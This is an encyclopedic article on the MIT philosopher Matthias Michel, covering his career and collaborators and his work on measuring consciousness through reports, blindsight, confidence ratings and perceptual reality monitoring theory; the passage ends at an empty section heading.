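# Matthias Michel: philosopher of consciousness science

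## Training, posts and collaborators

Matthias Michel is a philosopher of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on how researchers study consciousness. In much of his writing, he asks how a science can measure something it knows mainly through people's reports. A psychologist who wants to know whether a volunteer saw a faint shape on a screen, for example, mostly has to ask, and cannot inspect the experience to check the answer. Michel thinks that such measurement is possible. He has defended experimenters' tools against sceptics, but he has also criticised how experimenters interpret their results. He has applied the same question to psychiatry, animals and AI systems.

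Researchers want to measure phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. They disagree about what produces it, and four theories come up often. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many separate systems to use it. Higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents or monitors that state. According to recurrent processing theory, sensory areas can produce conscious perception largely on their own, once later stages of processing feed signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theorists equate consciousness with the way a system's parts act on one another as a single whole, beyond what they would do separately. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*,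 describe a field split between sensory and cognitive theories, with data supporting each. Supporters of the global workspace and integrated information theories agreed on experiments that could falsify their own claims, and a group called Cogitate ran them (The Transmitter, 2025). Michel is sympathetic to higher-order theories.

### From Paris to New York

Michel completed a doctorate in philosophy of science at Sorbonne Université in Paris in 2019. He was based at Sciences, Normes et Démocratie, a laboratory that the university shares with the CNRS, France's national research organisation. With Pascal Ludwig, a philosopher in the same laboratory, he wrote *Les données en première personne et l'expérimentation en psychologie*, which examines introspectionism, the view that people's private access to their own minds can directly justify scientific hypotheses.

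Michel was publishing well before the degree. The philosophers' directory PhilPeople lists two papers from 2017. One contributes to global workspace theory with a hypothesis about what the anterior insular cortex, a region folded deep inside the brain, does for the workspace. In the other, *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, he argued that reliance on reports had biased the search for the brain activity that goes with experience. He went on to focus more on method than on theory. By 2019 he had published a critique of a widely used rating scale for awareness. He had also studied the scientific literature of the nineteenth century and found that researchers already disagreed about whether people experience more than they can report and about the physical basis of consciousness, two questions that still divide the field.

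The order of Michel's next research posts is harder to establish. In *Matthias Michel*, an undated profile on the Université Libre de Bruxelles website, he wrote that after his doctorate he held a postdoc at New York University's center for mind, brain and consciousness, and then one in experimental psychology and philosophy in Brussels. At the time he was studying unconscious perception, the processing of a stimulus that affects a person's behaviour without their experiencing it. A paper from November 2020 lists his addresses as Brussels and the London School of Economics. But in July 2022 the podcast host Roxana Girju (2022), in *Subjective Experience, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced him as a philosopher working at the New York center. According to MIT News' *School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences welcomes nine new faculty*, his job before MIT was a Bersoff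 Faculty Fellowship in New York University's philosophy department.

Michel probably worked in New York both before and after Brussels. Two periods there, one soon after his doctorate and another under way by mid-2022, with Brussels and London in between, would fit all of these descriptions. This order is inferred, since none of the descriptions gives a start or end date for any of the posts, and the evidence for London is thin because it consists of one address on one paper.

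By the time of the 2022 podcast, Michel's interests had spread to mental disorders and AI. He told Girju that research on consciousness could deepen the understanding of mental disorders and their treatment. The main examples were fear and anxiety, which connect directly to his older work because researchers must again decide how much weight to give a patient's own account of the feeling. They ended by discussing whether AI systems could be conscious.

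### MIT and the Consciousness Club

Michel joined MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy in the fall of 2024, according to his MIT Philosophy faculty page. He is an assistant professor, and by November 2025 he also held the Old Dominion career development chair, one of MIT's named posts for junior faculty.

Several of the papers discussed in later sections date from his time at MIT. In autumn 2025 Michel (2025) announced three of them on social media: a long article with the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming on what conscious vision is for, a multi-author paper on indicators of consciousness in AI systems, and a short commentary urging researchers to bet on functionalism, the view that a state is the kind of mental state it is because of what it does. *Consciousness doesn't do that*, on which mental functions require consciousness, appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*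 in January 2026, as Grilo (2026) noted in a post of the same title. When Michel arrived, MIT listed which animals are sentient among his current questions. He has since given at least a provisional answer. In May 2026 Benjamin Daniel (2026) reported in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* that Michel is prepared to attribute consciousness to mammals, which have a cortex, and to birds, which have a structure that does the same job, but not to fish or insects.

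His most visible project at the university is the MIT Consciousness Club, which he runs with Earl Miller, a neuroscientist who studies memory, attention and goal-directed behaviour, with a focus on the prefrontal cortex. Michel has defended the view that this region is necessary for conscious perception. The MIT Human Insight Collaborative, which brings the humanities and the sciences together, funds the club through its SHASS+ Connectivity Fund.

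According to MIT News' *The science of consciousness*, the two organisers of the MIT Consciousness Club want to connect philosophy with cognitive neuroscience, involve researchers from the rest of the Boston area, and develop tools that measure consciousness objectively. The planned topics include the brain activity that accompanies experience, unconscious perception, and consciousness in animals and AI. The club holds a monthly lunchtime talk followed by questions, which Boston researchers can attend in person and others can join by video. Michel gave the first talk, on the evolution of visual consciousness, on September 19, 2025. The programme for the following months ran to April 2026 and included Rachel Denison of Boston University on how attention distorts subjective perception, the anesthesiologist George Mashour, and Melvyn Goodale of Western University in Canada.

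Michel credits Goodale's research with opening up the subject for him. Goodale holds that the brain has two visual systems, one conscious and one not, and that the nonconscious one guides fine movements, such as the way a hand adjusts its grip on an object. If he is right, a person can act skilfully on visual information that never enters experience, so skilled action doesn't show that the person consciously saw. The theory also raises the question of what the conscious system is for. Michel told MIT News that consciousness serves planning, not reacting. Part of his evidence is that experience lags behind the arrival of a signal, and he wants to know by how long.

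Miller's reasons for taking part are more medical. He works with the anesthesiologist Emery Brown and points out that older patients can decline mentally after general anesthesia, which makes doctors reluctant to operate on them. A good measure of how conscious a patient is would help. Most of Michel's papers are instead about how to tell whether an awake volunteer consciously saw something, such as a particular flash. A monitor that perfectly detected whether a patient is conscious at all might be useless for that task.

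Both men also talk about the standing of the field, a subject on which Michel has published. In 2018 he and his co-authors published the results of an online survey on the state of consciousness science, which included questions about funding and the status of the people who work in it. In February 2019, when he was finishing his doctorate or had just finished it, he was first author of a statement with 57 co-authors, *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness*. Michel, Beck and colleagues argued that the field could benefit neurology and mental health research, but that to do so it had to set funding priorities carefully, create jobs and deal with misrepresentation in the media. The signatories included defenders of rival theories, among them Stanislas Dehaene for the global workspace and Victor Lamme for recurrent processing. Five of the eight speakers in the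 club's first season were also signatories: Michel, Goodale, Mashour, Marisa Carrasco and Marco Tamietto.

### Collaborators

Michel's most frequent co-author on theoretical questions is Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan who wrote *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022). Lau studies subjective experience and metacognition, the mind's monitoring of its own processes. Together they have defended higher-order theories, replied to a sceptic about blindsight, and criticised some proponents of integrated information theory for switching between strong and weak versions of the theory. They have also written about the sociology of the field, suggesting in a 2019 paper that its preoccupation with the "hard problem", the question of why brain activity should come with any experience at all, had held back testable theories. On this view, the belief that consciousness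 is hard to explain may be partly self-fulfilling.

Fleming, who works at University College London, is also a specialist in metacognition. In 2022, three years before the article on conscious vision, he, Lau, Michel and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux wrote a paper on the role of memory in how experiences feel. Jorge Morales, who holds posts in psychology and philosophy at Northeastern University in Boston, works on perception, imagery and introspection. He and Michel wrote *Minority Reports*, which defends prefrontal theories against the charge that activity at the front of the brain reflects the act of reporting an experience and not the experience itself. Michel had raised a similar worry in 2017, when he argued that reports were distorting the search.

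Adrien Doerig, who models vision with artificial neural networks, has both debated Michel and written with him. Doerig and colleagues proposed criteria that any theory of consciousness should meet and doubted that higher-order theories could meet all of them. Michel and Lau defended those theories in reply. Michel and Doerig then wrote a paper together against local theories, which hold that processing in sensory areas is enough for consciousness. Doerig is also an editor of the volume for which Michel wrote a chapter on perceptual reality monitoring, the higher-order theory Michel favours.

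Michel's documented connection with Axel Cleeremans, a psychologist in Brussels, is looser. Cleeremans leads a group at the research center that hosted Michel's postdoc, and he signed the 2019 statement. One of the group's projects, funded by the European Research Council, has a more philosophical aim than most laboratory work. In her profile, doctoral student Léa Moncoucy says its central claim is that phenomenal experience has intrinsic value.

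Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, has written with Michel although he is among the best-known critics of the theories that Michel defends. In 1995 Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and decisions, and in 2011 he published an article declaring the higher-order approach defunct. Block's publication list includes a 2025 letter that he wrote with Michel, Morales and Lau, and a forthcoming reply to Fleming and Michel.

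The letter is about aphantasia, a condition in which people report having no visual imagery. In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues argued that many of these people form mental images but are not conscious of them. Some do as well as other people at mental rotation, which involves judging whether two shapes match when one has been rotated, and like other people they take longer when the angle is larger. In a memory experiment, researchers could decode the orientation of a remembered stimulus from the visual cortex equally well in people with weak and strong imagery, and the decoded signal predicted performance equally well in both groups.

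The philosopher Andrea Blomkvist had raised two difficulties for this view. The first is that the images should have their normal side effects, yet several studies found that aphantasics' pupils do not respond to imagined scenes and their skin does not react to imagined threats. Michel and his three colleagues answered that the participants may never have produced the images, since an instruction to picture something can seem impossible to follow for a person who has never been aware of doing so. This is a guess, and testing it requires an experiment that gives participants a reason to try. The second difficulty is that aphantasics recall fewer details of their past. Michel and his colleagues had a better reply to this one, based on blindsight, a condition in which patients with brain damage deny seeing a stimulus but identify its features well when made to choose. Aphantasics likewise volunteer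 little in free interviews but show on forced-choice tests that they did store the memories, so they may leave out details because they do not know they have them.

The authors noted that aphantasics take longer at mental rotation, and they did not claim that awareness is all aphantasics lack. But if the main idea is right, information can be available for rational decisions without being experienced, which they propose to call "blank access". For Michel's larger question, this would be another case in which a sincere report does not match the underlying processing.

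Ian Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, explains the same facts without unconscious images. He thinks people with aphantasia often lack imagery for how objects look but still have spatial imagery, which they use in tasks like rotation. Good rotation scores therefore don't favor either account. The comparison with blindsight won't persuade Phillips either, because he has argued that blindsight is degraded conscious vision in patients who are cautious about saying "seen".

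## Can consciousness be measured?

Scientists usually check whether an instrument such as a thermometer is accurate by comparing it with another instrument. Sceptics about the measurement of consciousness argue that researchers seem to have nothing to compare people's reports of their experiences with. In 2002, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a correlation between a brain signal and reports supports the reports only if the signal is itself an accurate measure of consciousness, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that without relying on reports. The philosopher Liz Irvine, the most thoroughgoing of the sceptics, concluded that researchers cannot even dismiss an extreme bias in reporting as a mistake.

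One possible solution is to study introspection, the capacity people use to report on their own experience, and learn what distorts it. Irvine doubts that this will be easy, because memory, association and other influences probably combine differently in each task and each person. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has called introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Michel answers both arguments in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2021), though his earlier work had given the sceptics considerable support.

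### What reports can get wrong

Many researchers are looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain states sufficient for an experience. A common method is to flash a shape about 50 milliseconds before a second image that masks it. The display is the same on every trial, but the volunteer sees the shape on some trials and misses it on others, and the researchers compare brain activity between the two. They need the volunteer's reports to sort the trials, and a person has to introspect before reporting an experience.

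In *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, Michel (2017) pointed out that any brain activity necessary for introspection will occur whenever a person reports an experience. It will therefore look like a correlate of consciousness even if the experience could happen without it. Michel called these false correlates methodological artefacts. Researchers can't exclude them by discarding late brain activity, because asking for reports can change how the brain processes a stimulus from early on.

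This argument shows only that a correlate could be an artefact. To show that a particular correlate is an artefact, Michel asked for evidence that the activity disappears in experiments without reports and that other research ties it to introspection. He thought the main correlates in global workspace theory already looked like artefacts by this test. But he conceded that experiments without reports are an imperfect check too, since volunteers may introspect without being asked.

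### The criterion problem

Reports are also hard to interpret. Michel notes in *The Old and New Criterion Problems* (2023) that in everyday life one can find out what people see by asking them. In experiments, however, the stimuli are often so faint or brief that volunteers are unsure. The criterion problem is deciding whether "I didn't see it" means that the person had no experience of the stimulus, or that they had a weak one and weren't willing to call it seeing.

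Signal detection theory makes the problem precise. Sensory activity fluctuates even when the screen is blank. A stimulus adds to that activity, but on any one trial the same level could come from noise alone. People therefore need a criterion, a strength that the signal must reach before they answer "seen". Researchers count the hits ("seen" when there was a stimulus) and the false alarms ("seen" when there was none), and calculate the person's sensitivity, d′:

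d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 69% becomes about 0.5. In the standard version of the theory, noise and signal vary by the same amount, and d′ is the distance between their averages. Here is a person whose d′ is about 1 and who becomes more and more cautious:

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
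|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 |
| Strict | 31% | 7% | −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 |
| Very strict | 7% | 0.6% | −1.5 − (−2.5) = 1 |

When the criterion goes from neutral to strict, reports of seeing the stimulus fall by more than half, with no loss of sensitivity. With the very strict criterion, the person denies seeing 93% of the stimuli. But when asked which of two intervals contained the stimulus, the same person chooses correctly about 76% of the time, because picking the stronger of two signals doesn't depend on how cautious the person is about saying "seen". An experimenter could easily mistake this result for unconscious perception.

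One response is to let people describe their experience in finer steps than "seen" and "unseen". Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard had participants design their own scale, and almost all settled on four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. The result was the 2004 Perceptual Awareness Scale.

In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (2018), Michel asked whether this scale measures consciousness at all, whereas most critics had asked how accurate it is. Philosophers of science call this the problem of coordination. To measure temperature with mercury, for instance, a scientist must know how mercury responds to heat, which is hard to learn without already being able to measure temperature. Researchers who use the awareness scale assume that a clearer experience is a more conscious one. Michel replied that clarity may belong to what a person experiences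 and not to their consciousness of it. Someone looking at a road sign in fog, for example, may be fully conscious of a blurry sign.

Ratings on the scale rise with performance on visual tasks, but this doesn't help show that the scale measures consciousness either. If the visual system builds a sharper image, people will answer more accurately and give higher ratings, whether or not they are more conscious of it.

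This matters for the search for brain correlates of consciousness. Researchers disagree about whether consciousness goes with a wave that peaks about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, towards the back of the brain, or one at about 300 milliseconds, at the front. Most studies using the scale support the early wave. In one, Andersen and colleagues could predict people's ratings from early signals in the occipital lobe, at the back, but not from later prefrontal signals. But if the ratings track clarity, the early wave may only reflect the brain building a clear or blurry image that becomes conscious later. Michel showed that the ratings alone can't rule this out, but not that it happens.

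### Calibration

Michel concluded in 2021 that researchers can calibrate their procedures for detecting consciousness, even though all this seems to support the sceptics. He thinks the sceptics wrongly assume that only an accurate procedure can be used to check another, and he cites the history of the thermometer against them.

The scientists who built the first thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, compared them with their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew sensation was unreliable but had no reason to think it was wrong in most ordinary cases, so agreement in those cases counted in the thermoscope's favour. Then they considered cases where sensation fails. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels hot and cold at once, though it can't be both. Thermoscopes did not have this problem, so scientists had reason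 to trust them over the sensations they had started from.

Michel runs the same argument with d′ in place of sensation and reports in place of the thermoscope. The better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, so d′ is a rough guide to consciousness in ordinary cases. A way of collecting reports gains some credibility if it agrees with d′ in those cases. Blindsight patients, however, identify stimuli well but deny seeing them. Since people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, Michel thinks d′ is probably the procedure that is wrong here. If so, reports that agree with d′ in ordinary cases but not in blindsight are the better guide. He claims only that nothing about consciousness makes this work impossible, not that anyone has completed it.

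The first step is in tension with his earlier paper. In 2018 he did not accept agreement with performance as evidence for the awareness scale, because clearer images could explain both the ratings and the performance. In 2021 he treated the same kind of agreement as an initial reason to trust reports. He could answer that this reason is weak and that his argument rests mainly on the comparison with blindsight, but then the argument depends heavily on whether the patients' denials are true. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) also criticises his reply to the sceptics as inadequate. It proposes that researchers repeatedly infer the best explanation of their data and use the regularities they find in nature to control for errors in introspection.

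Michel responds to the crazy-spaghetti argument that researchers only need to model the errors that push results in a consistent direction. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, tend to cancel out over hundreds of trials, and some personal habits cancel out across participants.

His main example is a 2010 experiment by Fleming and Raymond Dolan. Participants decided whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. People who saw the letters clearly should be willing to bet more, but a dislike of losing money might make them bet low anyway. Fleming and Dolan modelled how an ideal gambler and a loss-averse gambler would bet at each level of accuracy. The participants behaved like the loss-averse gambler, and other researchers later designed bets without losses.

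Michel adds that a procedure only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. In another 2010 experiment, Rounis and colleagues compared people who received magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex with people who received sham stimulation. An error that affected both groups equally would not have changed the comparison.

Fleming and Dolan found and measured a bias, which the sceptics had thought impossible. But their model describes how people should bet given how accurate they are, so it can reveal a fault in the betting without showing that betting tracks experience. To show that it does, Michel needs a reason to connect confidence with consciousness.

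### Confidence as a measure

In *Confidence in consciousness research* (2022), Michel begins by rejecting the simplest view of how confidence relates to consciousness, on which high confidence means that a person consciously saw the stimulus and a guess means that they didn't. He argues that if an experimenter paid him $100 for each "guess", he would answer "guess" every time, but his perception would stay the same.

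Someone who sees the stimuli consciously should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so researchers measure how well confidence follows accuracy. From the confidence ratings, they can work out the d′ that an ideal judge of their own accuracy would have needed to give the same ratings. This is called meta-d′, and dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. Michel compares the calculation to pouring water from one bucket into another and checking for a leak. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, and some of the information behind the person's answers did not reach their confidence judgements.

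The missing 30% would be unconscious perception if people judged their accuracy perfectly whenever the signal was conscious, never hallucinated a stimulus, and could use everything conscious in their confidence judgements. Michel admits that people don't meet the first two conditions and that the third is undecided, so he calls the method "probably quite inaccurate". He still considers it valid, meaning that it measures consciousness, however badly. Validity requires only one further condition, that unconscious signals make people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than conscious signals do.

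His central evidence is a 2014 experiment by Vlassova and colleagues. The experimenters first showed drifting dots to one eye and hid them by showing the other eye a more conspicuous display. Participants then judged which way a visible cloud of dots was drifting. They could not tell whether the hidden dots were drifting together. When the hidden dots had moved in the same direction as the visible ones, participants judged the visible ones more accurately, but neither their confidence nor their meta-d′ increased.

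Michel's condition predicts this. But he describes the effect of the hidden dots as registration by the visual system, which he distinguishes from perception by the person. Extending the finding to stimuli that people can identify without experiencing them requires assuming that such stimuli exist, which Phillips doubts.

### Blindsight and the cautious witness

In a 2016 debate with Block, Phillips warned that a person who denies seeing something may have seen it consciously but set a strict criterion for saying so. He applies this to GY, the best-studied blindsight patient, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). GY lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex in a road accident at the age of eight. He denies seeing flashes in most of the right half of his visual field, but in some conditions he can say almost without error which way a stimulus there is moving.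 Phillips thinks GY sees such stimuli consciously, though poorly and in an unusual way.

Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), measured GY's criterion. It was roughly neutral when he chose between two intervals. When he answered yes or no, it was about two standard deviations stricter, which matches the very strict criterion in the table above. For moving targets, GY was equally sensitive in both tasks after a standard mathematical correction, so caution could explain his denials. For static targets, he was more sensitive when choosing between intervals, even after the correction. Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's later suggestion that GY's criterion for static targets varies from trial to trial, which makes him look less sensitive in the yes-or-no task than he is.

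Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast and high-contrast ones. They doubt that this awareness explains the performance, since a patient can't identify a stimulus from a vague sense that something happened. Their best evidence is a 2011 experiment in which Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, so general caution probably doesn't explain the difference. But his bets followed his accuracy less closely on the blind side, where he knew that he was doing well overall but had trouble telling which answers were right.

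Phillips had anticipated the appeal to matched performance. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from the lamp's position, and does as well as someone who sees the colour. Experiences can therefore differ even when performance is equal, and people may set different criteria for them. Phillips explains a 2006 experiment by Lau and Richard Passingham in the same way. Healthy volunteers identified a shape equally well whether a mask followed it after 33 or 104 milliseconds, but they reported seeing it less often at 33. Phillips says that the shape and the mask fuse into one image at that interval, so people hesitate to say that they saw the shape. When Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment for *Absolute and relative blindsight* (2015), the difference disappeared once they used a measure of performance free of response bias.

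Michel and Lau think it unlikely that GY is doing something similar. He would need different criteria for his two sides, and would have to change them within the blind side as the contrast or speed of the stimulus changed. Healthy people are bad at switching between criteria like this. And if his experience were merely unfamiliar, he should have found it easier to judge after years of taking part in such studies.

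More importantly, they split the criterion in two. One criterion governs what a person says. The other, which they call perceptual, is a level of sensory activity below which there is no experience at all. They point out that neurons that code for elephants sometimes fire at random without giving anyone a faint experience of an elephant. If brain damage weakens the signals but leaves the perceptual criterion unchanged, patients will truthfully say that they see nothing, and their data will look the same as data from patients who are merely cautious about reporting what they see.

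Phillips considers one criterion simpler than two, but he has allowed that independent evidence for the perceptual criterion would put the two accounts on an equal footing. Michel and Lau offer several examples of such evidence. In one, Jin and Glickfeld altered activity in the visual cortex of mice, varying the change unpredictably from one presentation to the next. The animals' criterion shifted too fast for a change of strategy to explain it, and their sensitivity changed little. This is good evidence that sensory areas can shift a criterion. It is harder to show that signals below the criterion are not experienced, especially in mice.

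The verdict on GY depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should assume by default that all perception is conscious. GY's case probably isn't strong enough to overturn that assumption. Without that assumption, the betting results favour Michel and Lau. However, they say that single patients are hardly ever decisive, and GY has a second, small lesion whose effects are unclear.

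Michel also relies on blindsight in another debate. He and Lau hold that experimenters should treat the strength of the sensory signal as a confound when they compare conscious with unconscious perception. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel objects that a strong signal may be part of what consciousness is, in which case controlling for it would be like controlling for bone length in a study of height. Michel and Lau reply that blindsight separates signal strength from consciousness, but Phillips disputes this.

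### Testing healthy observers

Experiments on healthy people avoid the complications of brain damage, and Michel has helped run one. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could discriminate Vernier offsets, which are slight misalignments between two lines, without seeing them. To make the offsets hard to see, they either followed the lines with a mask or used a modern tachistoscope, a device for very brief presentations, to show them for only 1 to 3 milliseconds.

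Most earlier studies of this kind asked people what they saw without controlling for how strictly they used the word "seen". Amerio and colleagues used a bias-free task, a type in which people typically compare two presentations, so their strictness makes no difference. The team found some behavioural signs of perception without awareness, but nothing conclusive. They then simulated a series of observers to see which would produce the same data. The best match was an observer whose conscious access to the sensory evidence was slightly suboptimal, which corresponds to a small leak in Michel's bucket analogy.

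This result helps Phillips's case, because the evidence for unconscious perception was weak once the researchers controlled for the criterion, as he demands. Megan Peters, a co-author, had found something similar with Lau in a 2015 study of masked stimuli, which Michel's own *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* (2022) lists among the challenges to the orthodox view. But the experiment also supports Michel's account of calibration, since the team identified a source of error and designed a task to remove it.

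### The same disputes since the nineteenth century

Michel's historical work gives some reason to think that better tasks may not settle the larger disagreements. In *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, Michel (2019) found much the same research programme in the nineteenth century, though many researchers date their field to the early 1990s. The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart described mental representations competing to cross a threshold into consciousness, somewhat as global workspace theorists now describe information competing for broadcast. In 1872 the physicist John Tyndall wrote that even complete knowledge of the brain's molecules would not explain why their motions go with feelings. Physiologists such as Alexander Herzen set that question aside and looked for the "conditions of consciousness", much as researchers now look for neural correlates.

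They also got stuck on the same two disputes, over unreported experience and the physical basis of consciousness. Michel thinks this happened because the evidence underdetermines the theories, so supporters can keep a theory whatever the data by adjusting some other assumption. For example, when GY denies seeing a stimulus, Michel and Lau conclude that the signal was unconscious, while Phillips concludes that the report was cautious.

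In November 2026 Michel sounded more hopeful. MIT News' *Why are we conscious?* quotes his remarks to *Nature* about people who find the current understanding of consciousness too vague. He said that in the history of science, definitions come at the end of the process, not the beginning, and that researchers are now "in the thick of it".

The history of temperature partly supports Michel. Scientists built useful thermoscopes long before they had a good theory of heat. But they could tell where sensation had failed, because everyone agreed that lukewarm water can't be both hot and cold. Michel uses blindsight as the equivalent case for d′, and Phillips does not accept that d′ fails there. Unless researchers find a case that both sides accept, more than a century of repeated disputes supports the sceptic more than Michel. His optimism has to rest on tools that Herbart and Herzen lacked. With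 d′, meta-d′ and bias-free tasks, researchers can now separate how well people see from how readily they say that they see.

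## What consciousness is, where it arises and what it is for

In the debate over blindsight, Michel and Lau argued that there is a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which there is no experience. Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), the higher-order theory that Lau developed and Michel defends, describes a mechanism that could set that level.

### A monitor between perception and belief

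Neurons that represent a face usually fire because a face is there, but not always. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel points out that random noise can drive them as strongly as a real face does. When people remember a scene that has left the screen, researchers can still decode it from activity in visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can also activate the neurons that represent it before it appears. The person shouldn't believe that the thing is in front of them in any of these cases, so Michel thinks there must be a gateway between perception and belief, which he calls the discriminator, or perceptual reality monitor.

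A signal in a sensory area reaches the monitor if it is strong enough and lasts long enough. The monitor then estimates whether the signal was caused by something in the world, by noise, or by the brain itself, as with a memory. The main cue is probably how far the activity rises above the usual noise. Another cue is whether the image changes when you want it to, which makes it more likely to be imagined. This cue is fallible, because you can also change what you see by moving your eyes.

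The monitor's output goes to the systems that form beliefs and guide decisions. Michel compares it to a pointer in computing, a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The belief system can then look up the address and find the signal. According to PRM, the person is conscious of the dot when this happens. Without the pointer, the brain may still process the dot, but unconsciously. The theory also explains why illusions persist when people know about them. The knowledge doesn't change the monitor's output, so people still feel inclined to believe what they see.

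If PRM is right, people should make predictable mistakes when the monitor misestimates the noise. In several studies, when neurons in the visual cortex were more excitable just before a stimulus, people were more confident and rated the stimulus as more visible, though they were no more accurate. They also reported more stimuli that weren't there. Michel suggests that the monitor is calibrated to a constant level of noise and so misclassifies the extra activity as a signal. Blindsight could be the opposite mistake. Brain damage weakens both signal and noise, and a monitor still set for the old level of noise will reject real signals.

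Researchers can also try to fool the monitor. With a tiny projector mounted on a contact lens, they can make an image move exactly with the eye, which objects in the world don't normally do. The image usually fades from view, as PRM predicts. But this doesn't show that a separate monitor filters it out, because the visual system might discard such signals itself.

Mental imagery is a harder case for PRM, because people are conscious of images they know aren't real. Fleming and Michel accept the awkward consequence that the monitor tags a conscious image as real and other processes then overrule it. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming give some evidence that people can confuse imagery with perception, describing a detection task in which people sometimes took imagined signals for perceived ones. But a person who vividly pictures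 a beach doesn't usually feel any urge to believe they are on one.

### Why experiences feel as they do

Michel says that PRM by itself explains only which states are conscious, not why seeing red feels different from seeing green. In 2022 he, Lau, LeDoux and Fleming proposed that memory explains this difference.

They start from how people describe colours. Red is a bit like orange or pink, and less like blue. On their view, a complete list of how similar red is to every other possible experience would fully describe what seeing red is like. To avoid explaining one feeling by another, they define similarity by how hard it is to tell two stimuli apart. This gives a map of possible experiences, which they call a mental quality space, where scarlet and crimson are close together and blue is further away.

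The four authors suggest that people learn this map and keep it as an implicit memory, like a skill they can't put into words. The circuits that monitor sensory signals already need some information about what different sensory neurons represent, so they could store the map too. When the monitor accepts a signal for red, the person knows without effort how red compares with other experiences. More complex experiences also draw on explicit memories. Fear, for example, may depend on what a person remembers about danger and about themselves.

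Some evidence suggests that frontal areas can store such maps. In one study, volunteers imagined moving between mixtures of two odours, and part of their prefrontal cortex showed a hexagonal pattern of activity like the one the brain uses to map physical space. Much more evidence would be needed to show that the map determines how the odours smell. Philosophers who think colour experience could be inverted will object that two people might have the same map and see different colours.

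### The prefrontal cortex

Michel thinks the monitor is probably in the prefrontal cortex. In monkeys, activity in the lateral part of this region differs between seeing an item and remembering one. In people, the size of a groove near the front of the brain correlates with how well they distinguish real events from imagined ones.

Local theorists, including Block, answer that the prefrontal cortex may be involved only in what people do with an experience. A volunteer who sees a face also thinks about it and prepares to report it. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed a different image to each of a volunteer's eyes, so that the volunteer's perception switched back and forth between the two. When they tracked the switches through eye movements and pupil size instead of asking for reports, much of the frontal activity disappeared.

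Block also argues that people experience more than they can report. His best-known example is George Sperling's 1960 experiment, in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. They could name only about four of the twelve. But if a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Block concludes that they experienced nearly all the letters, though most were lost before they could be reported. If so, experience doesn't depend on the limited systems that people use to hold and report information.

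*Consciousness and Metacognition (II)*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, lists Block's argument as an indirect challenge to PRM. Michel's monitor is not a memory store, and people needn't be able to report everything it accepts. Sperling's result would count directly against PRM only if the monitor could handle no more items than people can report.

In *Minority Reports*, Morales and Michel answered the argument about reports. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they don't think the need to report explains why brain activity differs between conscious and unconscious trials, because volunteers have to answer on both, if only to say that they saw nothing. This is a good reply to the claim that prefrontal activity comes merely from making a report. It is weaker against Block's version, because a person who sees a face has more to think about than one who sees nothing, and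 may think about it even when nobody asks.

Michel argued in 2017 that the main correlates in global workspace theory looked like artefacts of introspection, but he now holds that prefrontal activity distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception whether or not people have to report. PRM also requires less of the prefrontal cortex than some rival theories do, because the prefrontal cortex needs to contain only pointers, not copies. Researchers should therefore be able to tell from prefrontal activity whether someone is conscious of a line, but not necessarily which way the line tilts, so failing to decode the tilt would not refute PRM.

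A more direct test is to change prefrontal activity and see whether experience changes. Michel co-authored a proposal to do this with focused ultrasound, which concentrates sound waves on a small target in the brain without surgery and can reach deeper than magnetic stimulation. Researchers could alter activity in prefrontal and sensory areas in turn while volunteers look at faint stimuli. If the prefrontal theory is right, altering the relevant prefrontal activity should change what people see. If localists are right, it should change only what people do with the experience, unless the effect spreads back to sensory areas. The experimenters would also have to rule out a change in how willing people are to say "seen" (the criterion problem).

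### When a later stimulus changes an earlier one

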